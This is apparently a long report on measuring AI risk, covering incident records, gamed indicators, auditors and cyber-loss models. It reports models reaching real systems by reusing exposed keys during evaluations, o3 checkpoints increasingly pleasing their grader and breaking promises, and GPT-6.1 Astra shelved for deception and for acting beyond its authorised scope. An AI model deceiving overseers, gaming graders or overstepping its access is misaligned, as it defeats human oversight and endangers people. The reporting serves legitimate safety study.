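If older models are good enough for these attacks, their abilities alone can't explain why attacks rose in September, because those models had already been available for some time. The spread of ready-made frameworks is a more plausible explanation, and it would fit experiments on elicitation in which the same model sometimes scored much higher with better supporting software. Access, cost and the number of attempts therefore seem to explain the autumn attacks better than the best model's score. Nobody has published the data needed to separate their effects, such as the number of attackers or the share of attempts that succeed.

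The leading models have also continued to improve. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that this followed a test in which two models solved the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built. The result is a reason to expect more capable attacks once similar abilities become cheap, though it came too late to explain a rise that began in September.

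### Delays and gaps in the records

Officials were slow to recognise the rise in attacks. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's article of 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026), still described no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The statements may refer to slightly different things, but anyone reassured in October by the lack of a visible rise would have been wrong. The June warning, which was based on what AI could do,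 was more useful.

Records can lag months behind attacks because a victim may take that long to discover a breach, investigators need time to establish how it happened, and an agency needs enough cases to see a pattern. Japanese companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the October figures show when companies found breaches, not necessarily when the attacks took place.

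Many incidents go unrecorded. Victims may not notice them, or may not report them to avoid embarrassment. The Japanese figures also exclude financial and telecommunications firms. A rising count can reflect better reporting rather than more incidents, as may have happened with the leaks at Texas City.

A count of incidents also needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations, users or attempted attacks. If reports of harmful chatbot answers double while the number of conversations triples, the number of reports per conversation has fallen by a third, although the total harm may have doubled. Developers of hosted models know how much people use them, but outsiders usually don't. The developer of an open-weight model can't know how much people use it once they have downloaded it.

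Near misses could provide earlier evidence of danger. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, as Martin reported in September. UKTN (2026) described an incident that the AI Security Institute had disclosed from its own testing. Such disclosures are valuable, but a developer that looks carefully for incidents and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

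### Proposals and legal duties

Proposals for AI incident reporting are meant to fill these gaps. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI, and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. It also proposes a way to share each report with every developer whose system might have the same flaw, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on others.

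The EU and California now require reports from developers of the most advanced models. The EU requires them under its AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. California requires them under SB 53, a 2025 law.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Who receives reports | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
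| What developers must report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

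Most of these categories require serious harm to have happened already. California's rule on deception is an exception, because developers must report cases that meet its conditions even if nobody was hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

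The GPT-4o update probably would not have met either definition, based on OpenAI's account, which mentions no death or serious injury. The autumn cyberattacks expose another gap, because victims report to privacy regulators and cybersecurity agencies, while the AI laws apply to developers, who may never learn that an attacker used a copy of their model. Authorities would need to combine the two sets of records to find out which models contributed to which attacks. A count of incidents would not be enough, so reports would also need to identify the model and the software around it where investigators can determine them.

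Even a complete record would provide little information about the rarest disasters, just as ten years without a major accident is only weak evidence that an industrial plant is well run. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that current safeguards allow a catastrophe once every 20 years on average or once every 2,000 years. After two years without a catastrophe, they should raise their probability for the safer case only from 50% to about 52%.

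## How rewards and penalties change what a score means

A company may use a safety indicator to set bonuses, and a developer may use one to decide whether to release a model. The people affected then have a reason to change the indicator, and the easiest way to do that may not improve safety.

Two observations from the 1970s describe this problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, noted that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it tracks. If a school teaches only what is in the exam, the marks become less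 informative and the teaching gets worse.

Safety indicators can go wrong in this way through at least four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | At an industrial plant | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting favourable results | Quoting the best year | Running a test many times and reporting the most reassuring result |
| Improving the score without the thing it measures | Shortening a course so that more people complete it | Training a model on questions that resemble the test |
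| Moving effort away from what is unmeasured | Enforcing seat-belt rules while pipes corrode | Looking only for the dangers named in a safety framework |
| Hiding failures | Not recording an injury | Leaving a failed trial out of a report |

Hiding failures usually takes some dishonesty, but the others can happen in a company where everyone means well. They also need different remedies. For instance, a complete list of results exposes selection but doesn't help when a model has trained on the test questions.

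### What BP paid for

Most workers at BP's Texas City refinery received a bonus that depended on the performance of the whole site. According to Hopkins in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, cost cutting made up 50% of the bonus and safety only 10%, and BP measured safety by the number of recordable injuries. Senior managers had individual contracts that gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction. Health, safety and environmental measures typically made up less than 20%, and they covered deaths, injuries, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety.

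BP's injury rate was low, and it improved so much in 2004 that the company made an extra payment to the whole workforce, although three workers died at the refinery that year. Losses of containment, which did not affect anyone's bonus, were rising at the same time.

It is surprising that such a small share of the bonus could have had much effect. If a worker's full bonus were $5,000, at most $500 of it would have depended on the injury rate, and no individual could do much to change the rate for the whole site. Hopkins suggests that praise and criticism matter as well as money, since a bonus is also a sign that the company thinks someone has done well. For the most senior executives, who earn far more from shares, he thinks the effect of a safety bonus must be almost entirely symbolic.

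BP had once rewarded a process safety measure too. The refinery closed 95% of its process safety action items in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the fall to the measure's removal from the bonus formula in 2003. If the manager was right, the bonus had helped keep the closure rate high. Rewards can improve process safety work as well as injury rates when the company bases them on measures of that work.

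Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The injury rate may be low partly because workers did not report some injuries, and a bonus for low numbers gives them a reason not to. The explanation for the closure rate is one manager's view, and the change coincided with pressure to cut spending. The 95% figure may also have been inflated, because while bonuses depended on closing action items, staff had a reason to mark some as closed after a superficial fix. Part of the later fall could therefore be due to more honest record-keeping instead of less work.

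### Counting activity and counting failures

The Baker Panel recommended that BP make a significant part of the pay of refinery managers, supervisors and workers depend on process safety. Hopkins supported the idea but warned that people would start to manage the indicator instead of the hazard, and that some indicators make this easier than others.

Counts of activity are the easiest to inflate. A manager who has to train 200 people by December can cut a two-day course to one day "in good conscience", as Hopkins put it, believing that one day is enough. But a manager who wants to report fewer failed alarms without fixing any has to leave some out, which is dishonest. Hopkins therefore preferred failure counts for bonus schemes and urged extreme care with activity counts. If a site falls behind on its inspections, he wrote, the company should first find out why. The site may be short of staff,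 and a penalty would encourage inspectors to rush.

Failure counts still need careful definitions. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire included soot inside a distillation tower, a shorted switch and a burning vehicle parked beside a process unit, but not a fire in an office rubbish bin. Without such a list, a manager could argue in good faith that a small electrical fault was not a fire.

Some important work can't be counted. Hopkins gives the example of a personnel manager, who has no control over gas leaks but can make sure safety-critical jobs have enough staff. In one company he studied, the chief executive wrote individual safety objectives for senior managers and judged the results on a four-step scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all". Such judgements are harder for managers to game by adjusting a count, but they depend on the chief executive knowing and caring about the hazard.

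Unlike most industrial indicators, tests of dangerous capabilities can produce a more reassuring number when less work goes into them. A developer can lower a model's score by giving it fewer attempts, a smaller token budget or simpler tools. Each choice can have an innocent reason, such as cost. A low capability score therefore resembles an activity count more than a failure count, because a developer can improve it in good conscience without making anything safer.

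### The lowest of ten tests

Selection can have a large effect even if every result is genuine. Suppose a model's true danger on some scale is 50, and the developer may release it with light safeguards if it scores below 45. If the test has random error with a standard deviation of 5, a single test will give a score below 45 about 16% of the time.

Now suppose the developer runs the test ten times and reports the lowest score. The chance that all ten results are 45 or higher is 0.841 to the power of 10, or about 18%. The other 82% of the time, the developer can report a score below the threshold.

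| What the developer reports | Chance of a score below 45 |
|---|---|
| One test | 16% |
| A second test whenever the first score is 45 or higher | 29% |
| Lowest of ten tests | 82% |
| Average of ten tests | 0.08% |

The second row describes one-sided checking, which careful people might do. They look for a fault in the test when a result is alarming, find one and rerun the test, but they have less reason to look when a result is reassuring. This nearly doubles the chance of false reassurance, although each rerun may be reasonable.

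The same ten tests are strong evidence if the developer reports their average, because the random errors mostly cancel. But averaging can't remove an error that all ten tests share, such as a scaffold that limits the model's performance each time.

To correct for seeing only the lowest score, a reader has to know that it is the lowest and how many scores there were. If it is the lowest of ten, the reader would have to require a score below about 39.4, instead of 45, to keep the chance of false reassurance at 16%.

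Public leaderboards provide evidence that AI developers do select results. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations of test error above their true level.

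Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Testing several versions is a sensible way to develop a product, and the best-scoring version may be better than the others, though probably by less than the difference in scores. The study shows that developers select the best-scoring version when the rules allow it and a good ranking is valuable. But it concerns popularity, where companies want high scores, and does not show that developers choose the lowest results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

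### Training a model to please its grader

In AI, a score can also become a target during training. Reinforcement learning gives a model tasks, scores its responses with an automated grader and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the developer wants, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants.

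In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a way to tell whether a model is acting on what it believes its grader rewards or on what it believes its developers want. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

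Changing only what the model believed about the grader would have left the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. Making the model believe that the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leaders rules out this explanation. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

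They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The trend was similar across 14 programming tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to follow the grader generally rose during training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

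These results come from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 behaved. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. The gaps between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because both sets of documents made the earlier version keep its promises more often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

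Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking could make alignment tests less informative. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour can get an excellent score, but that score would be weak evidence of how it behaves when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool. Training on more examples may not solve the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well on those too. This can happen even if the developer is trying to train an honest model and uses the test in good faith.

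Capability tests may be less affected. A model that seeks high scores should show its full ability on a hacking test if it expects the grader to reward success. The result could be falsely reassuring if the model expects a reward for failing.

### Promises and penalties

Developers also face incentives when they write their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

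Many of the lost points came from vague wording. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions, including a pause in development. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry while every company kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments between versions without a clear justification.

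California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines could discourage companies from making precise commitments, since vague ones are harder to break. The fines can't explain most of the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found, because the law was not yet in force. The researchers accept that companies may have kept their options open because of real technical uncertainty. The effect of the fines will be easier to judge from later versions of the frameworks.

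The ratings could become a target too. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best practice that any of the 12 companies had committed to for each criterion. But they rated whether a commitment was present in the document, not its quality, and they warn that companies may not do what they commit to in writing. A company could therefore raise its rating a lot by copying other companies' text. The criteria also come largely from an earlier framework whose lead author helped with the ratings, so other experts might have chosen different ones. The low scores are good evidence that these documents give outsiders little to hold companies to, but weaker evidence about how carefully each company works.

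### A model that failed its tests

Despite these incentives, bad results sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had reportedly done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

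OpenAI gave up a lot with this decision, because it had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. In 2025 it had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite its testers' unease, but this time the warning came from the test results.

A capability result had also affected a release that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards before release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

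In both cases the tests gave a warning and OpenAI acted on it, which shows that developers do not always find a way round an unwelcome score. The cases are weaker evidence about false reassurance, because that occurs when a dangerous model passes and the developer releases it. Nobody can identify such a case until someone discovers the danger by other means.

A blocked release also changes what later scores mean, because developers now know which results can stop a launch. If they retrain a model until it passes the tests its predecessor failed, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to pass those particular tests. New tests not used in the retraining would help show which happened.

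*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that voluntarily holds back one model can just as freely release the next when its finances or its competitors make delay more expensive.

### External auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for outside checks. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

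- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the first dates, which the companies agreed on in December.

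| What each company should have | Due date |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that the safeguards must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

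Auditors could help most with selection and hidden failures, if the company gives them a record of every test run, not just those in its published report. With ten scores instead of one, an auditor can take the average. The auditor would need to run new tests to find out whether a model has merely learned to pass familiar ones. Auditors may help least with dangers that nobody measures. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and unintended hacking, and a company that pays for an audit of those has little reason to pay for a wider search.

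Each company will hire its own auditor, so an auditor that delays a profitable release may lose the client. It may never face consequences for missing a rare danger. Publishing the findings or letting someone other than the company choose the auditor would reduce this pressure to approve releases.

An accurate audit can also fail to change much, as BP's internal audit did in 2004. The accord's board committee is meant to hear from the auditors as well as from the teams that run the controls, which would make it harder to keep bad news from the board. This is an improvement on paper, and it addresses a weakness identified by Stelling and colleagues, who gave seven of their 12 companies a zero for internal audit.

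The dates are less demanding. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are not due until a month after the companies hire the auditors, so the first audits may start before there is an agreed standard.

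## Models that turn test scores into estimates of harm

If one AI model solves 48% of a set of hacking tasks and its successor solves 55%, the successor is probably better at hacking. But the scores don't show how many more break-ins to expect or what they would cost. Estimating that requires a risk model, which is an explicit description of how a hazard leads to a harm, with a number for each step. Risk analysts call a measurement a key risk indicator if a risk model links it to the probability or size of a harm.

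### An equation for cyber losses

The formula for counting breaches in the autumn 2026 cyberattacks needs only one more factor, the damage each breach does, to give an estimate of losses:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected yearly loss |
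|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| More capable AI model | 100 | 2 | 7% | $1 million | $14 million |
| Cheap access to the old model | 300 | 4 | 5% | $1 million | $60 million |
| Both changes | 300 | 4 | 7% | $1 million | $84 million |

A hacking benchmark could detect only the smaller of the first two changes, the improvement that raises the loss to $14 million. A given rise in score also doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in losses, because the same rise in the success rate adds $4 million when there are few attacks and $24 million when there are many.

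### SaferAI's six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, set out a six-step way to obtain real inputs for estimates of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In their most detailed example, gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays.

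To choose scenarios, the analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations in the cyber study. They then drop those that are unrealistic, historically rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. That study kept nine, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

**Building the sequence of events.** Each scenario has the four factors in the equation above, and the analysts divide the probability of success into the steps an attack requires. For example, a ransomware gang has to get into the network, run its own code, gain administrator rights and reach other machines before it can steal and encrypt the files. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, but the more finely analysts divide an attack, the more likely they are to leave out a route that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for.

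To estimate the risk without AI, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks, and narrowed these to ten gangs that fit the scenario. They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. The attack has nine uncertain steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, and multiplying these chances gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average, mostly for recovery. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

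To serve as a **key risk indicator**, a benchmark has to be relevant to the attack, respected by researchers and hard enough that the best AI models still fail many of its tasks. From 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, the study picked Cybench, a set of contest-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Some matches are poor. For example, the study used Cybench as the indicator for ransom negotiations, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles reveal something about how well a gang could encrypt files.

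**Experts estimate what the scores mean.** For each factor, the experts estimate what the value would be if a given task were the hardest the AI could solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Then they discuss their answers and revise them separately. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the study used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented experts.

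**The analysts combine the estimates by simulation.** A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. The analysts can then state, for example, the probability that expected losses exceed $1 billion a year.

### Results of the cyber study

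The study estimated that the AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The best scores it used from that time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Its estimates were significantly higher for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The table gives the most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The values in the two columns with AI come from the simulated experts.

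| Factor | Without AI | AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about the total. For the AI of autumn 2025, 90% of the simulated losses fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold range. For AI that solves every task, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges overlap so much that the study is weak evidence about the size of the loss in either case. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think comparing risks can help people set priorities.

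The human experts expected much larger increases in the ransomware scenario than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed among themselves about what keeps people out of the ransomware business. Some argued that the main barrier is getting accepted by an established criminal group, and that AI can't remove it. One such group had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware. A hacking benchmark can't settle this disagreement, which is about how criminals operate rather than what AI can do.

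In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of autumn 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study calculates the average as

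mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the possible range is 1 to 40, the mean is 13.5. An expert who keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15 lowers the mean to 10, even if they don't believe AI deters anyone. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, so the apparent benefit is doubtful.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any scenario. The simulated experts predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts. The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is a reason to doubt this, since cheap, automated attempts seem to explain it better than the best model's ability does.

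Murray and colleagues compared one part of their estimate with real losses. By their figures, the ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone else in the business earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, compared with the roughly $813 million that victims actually paid in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test because ransoms are only a fifth of the estimated cost of an attack, the number of criminals is itself an assumption, and an overestimate of one factor could cancel an underestimate of another. The comparison also covers only the risk without AI, so it provides no evidence about how much AI adds.

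### Coarse bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, April 2025) modifies a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers traditionally divide a system into parts, find out how often each part fails and combine the rates. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and an AI system might fail in ways its designers never considered. For rare events with little or no history, assessors using the adapted method therefore choose a broad band, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, instead of a single probability.

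Their framework also starts from a different place. SaferAI's cyber scenarios begin with an attacker and a target, while Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors trace how each of these could lead to harm to society, write down their evidence and assumptions, and place the likelihood and severity of the harm in bands. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the likelihood is the product of three probabilities:

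P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.03 gives 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. An assessor would choose the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which would still be correct if one of the three values were really three times as high. This margin for error is useful because most inputs in this subject are guesses.

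However, a band can hide a large change. In the invented cyber example, cheap access raised the loss from $10 million to $60 million, and both figures fit in a band from $10 million to $100 million. A single band can also be too narrow. The 90% range for ransomware losses with the AI of autumn 2025 extends into four tenfold bands, so an assessor who picked just one would seem far more certain than SaferAI's simulation justifies. Bands are useful for sorting rare catastrophes with no past cases to count, but a simulation is better for common crimes, where analysts need to notice if losses double and can eventually check whether they did.

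### A reliability engineer's comparison

Oil companies also use bands. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that these companies sort hundreds or thousands of risks by severity and by yearly likelihood, rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Very roughly, the highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. NASA accepts more, up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission.

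These engineers usually have years or decades of failure records and detailed models of what causes accidents. The essay notes that AI developers have benchmarks instead. It still gives a rough likelihood of AI causing human extinction, 5% to 10%, which was the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The low end of that range is about 17,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, when he decided to quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million.

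The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the survey figure covers the whole field of AI rather than one project in one year, and because it leaves out the benefits. But even if the survey answer were 100 times too high, the corrected figure would still be far above Compton's limit. A coarse estimate can therefore be enough for a decision when it is far from the limit. The estimate is weak because the survey records opinions, whereas Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from known physics. There is no failure data to challenge someone who thinks extinction by AI is practically impossible.

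The engineer also asks developers to publish their residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions, and knew of no major developer that had done so. This number is hard to produce because some failures are hidden. A gap in a misuse filter, like a flat spare tyre, may go unnoticed until the filter is needed. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of the cyber study and assumed that attackers have full use of the AI, since determined attackers can usually get round the restrictions. They also assumed that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions could make the estimated losses too high.

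### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

Critics can fairly say that there is too little data, since criminals rarely publish their failures. One count put ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million, or about 160,000 for each criminal the cyber study assumes, presumably because it included every automated scan or email. Murray and colleagues instead made three other estimates of a gang's yearly attempts, 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. They reply that experts can see exactly where they disagree when the numbers are published.

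Explicit numbers also let people test a forecast. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per gang will rise enough for security companies to see it in their records. This would be a useful test, but the result may be unclear because the simulated experts' most likely figures imply a rise of only 25%, and ransomware changes a lot from year to year even without better AI. In one survey, the average payment halved between 2024 and 2025.

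A simulation can also make guesses look like measurements. Running it 100,000 times reduces the error in the arithmetic, but adds no information about criminals. The ranges help only if the experts know how uncertain they are, and some apparently didn't. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, seemingly because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Expert review may catch mistakes. When SaferAI secretly altered three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, the reviewer objected to all three. But this test involved only one reviewer, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than honest ones.

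SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, so even good ranges can leave out the worst outcomes. An average of $10 million a year could mean a steady loss of $10 million or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the risk of rare, extreme losses and recommend modelling these separately.

Multiplying the average chances of passing each step of an attack can give too low an estimate of the risk when the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of nine steps at the half of companies with weak defences, and a 10% chance at the other half. The average chance at each step is 50%, which multiplied over nine steps gives 0.2%. The true chance of a complete attack on a randomly chosen company is about 19%, nearly 100 times as high, because an attacker who passes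 one step is probably inside a weak company and so is likely to pass each of the others.

SaferAI asks experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has passed the one before. In this example, the chance at the second step would then be 82% instead of 50%. That solves the problem if experts can make the adjustment in their heads, which is difficult. The simulation still leaves out other links, such as the possibility that a higher success rate might attract more attackers. Weak elicitation is a more serious problem, because an understated benchmark score would lower every estimate based on it at the same time, making the final dollar estimate of harm falsely reassuring. Murray and colleagues think that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it.

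No method can assign a probability to a scenario that nobody has thought of. SaferAI prefers to model kinds of attack that have happened before, and argues that this is reasonable for forecasts of about a year because new kinds are probably a small part of the total over that period. That argument is weaker for catastrophes, since the worst one may well be new. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any estimate of AI's effect still gives zero, so the analysts would have to guess the new number directly. Wisakanto and colleagues try to find overlooked scenarios by working through an AI system's abilities one by one. To cover the scenarios this misses, they recommend adding a generous margin to the estimated risk, but there is no record from which to calculate its size.

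## Choosing signals for a specific failure pathway

A risk model that divides a harm into steps also gives a company a list of things to measure. After Texas City, safety specialists in the chemical and oil industries developed two systems for choosing these measurements. In the British system, a site sets indicators for each of its safeguards, while in the American system, companies sort incidents into tiers so they can compare their records.

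### Indicators for each safeguard

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the chemical industry began work on process safety indicators after the incidents at Grangemouth. This work led to HSE's guide *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from which Hopkins drew his three types of indicator. The table follows one of the guide's examples, about equipment that wears out.

| Decision | Example |
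|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Equipment fails because a part has worn out |
| Which safeguard should prevent it | Planned inspection and maintenance |
| What success looks like | No safety-critical equipment fails through wear |
| Lagging indicator | Number of such failures |
| Leading indicator | Share of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule |
| Tolerance | How many late inspections the company accepts before senior managers hear about it |

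HSE advises that the management team, rather than the person responsible for the work, set the tolerance. This lets managers decide in advance when to step in and keeps the people under scrutiny from choosing a lenient limit. But a tolerance has no effect if nobody responds when a site exceeds it. In 2004, Texas City missed its target for closing process safety action items, and its managers still concentrated on personal safety.

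HSE also recommends comparing the leading and lagging indicators. If inspections are on schedule but equipment keeps wearing out, the inspections are probably ineffective. If inspections are late but nothing fails, HSE suggests that the company is measuring the wrong activity. The company may also have been lucky.

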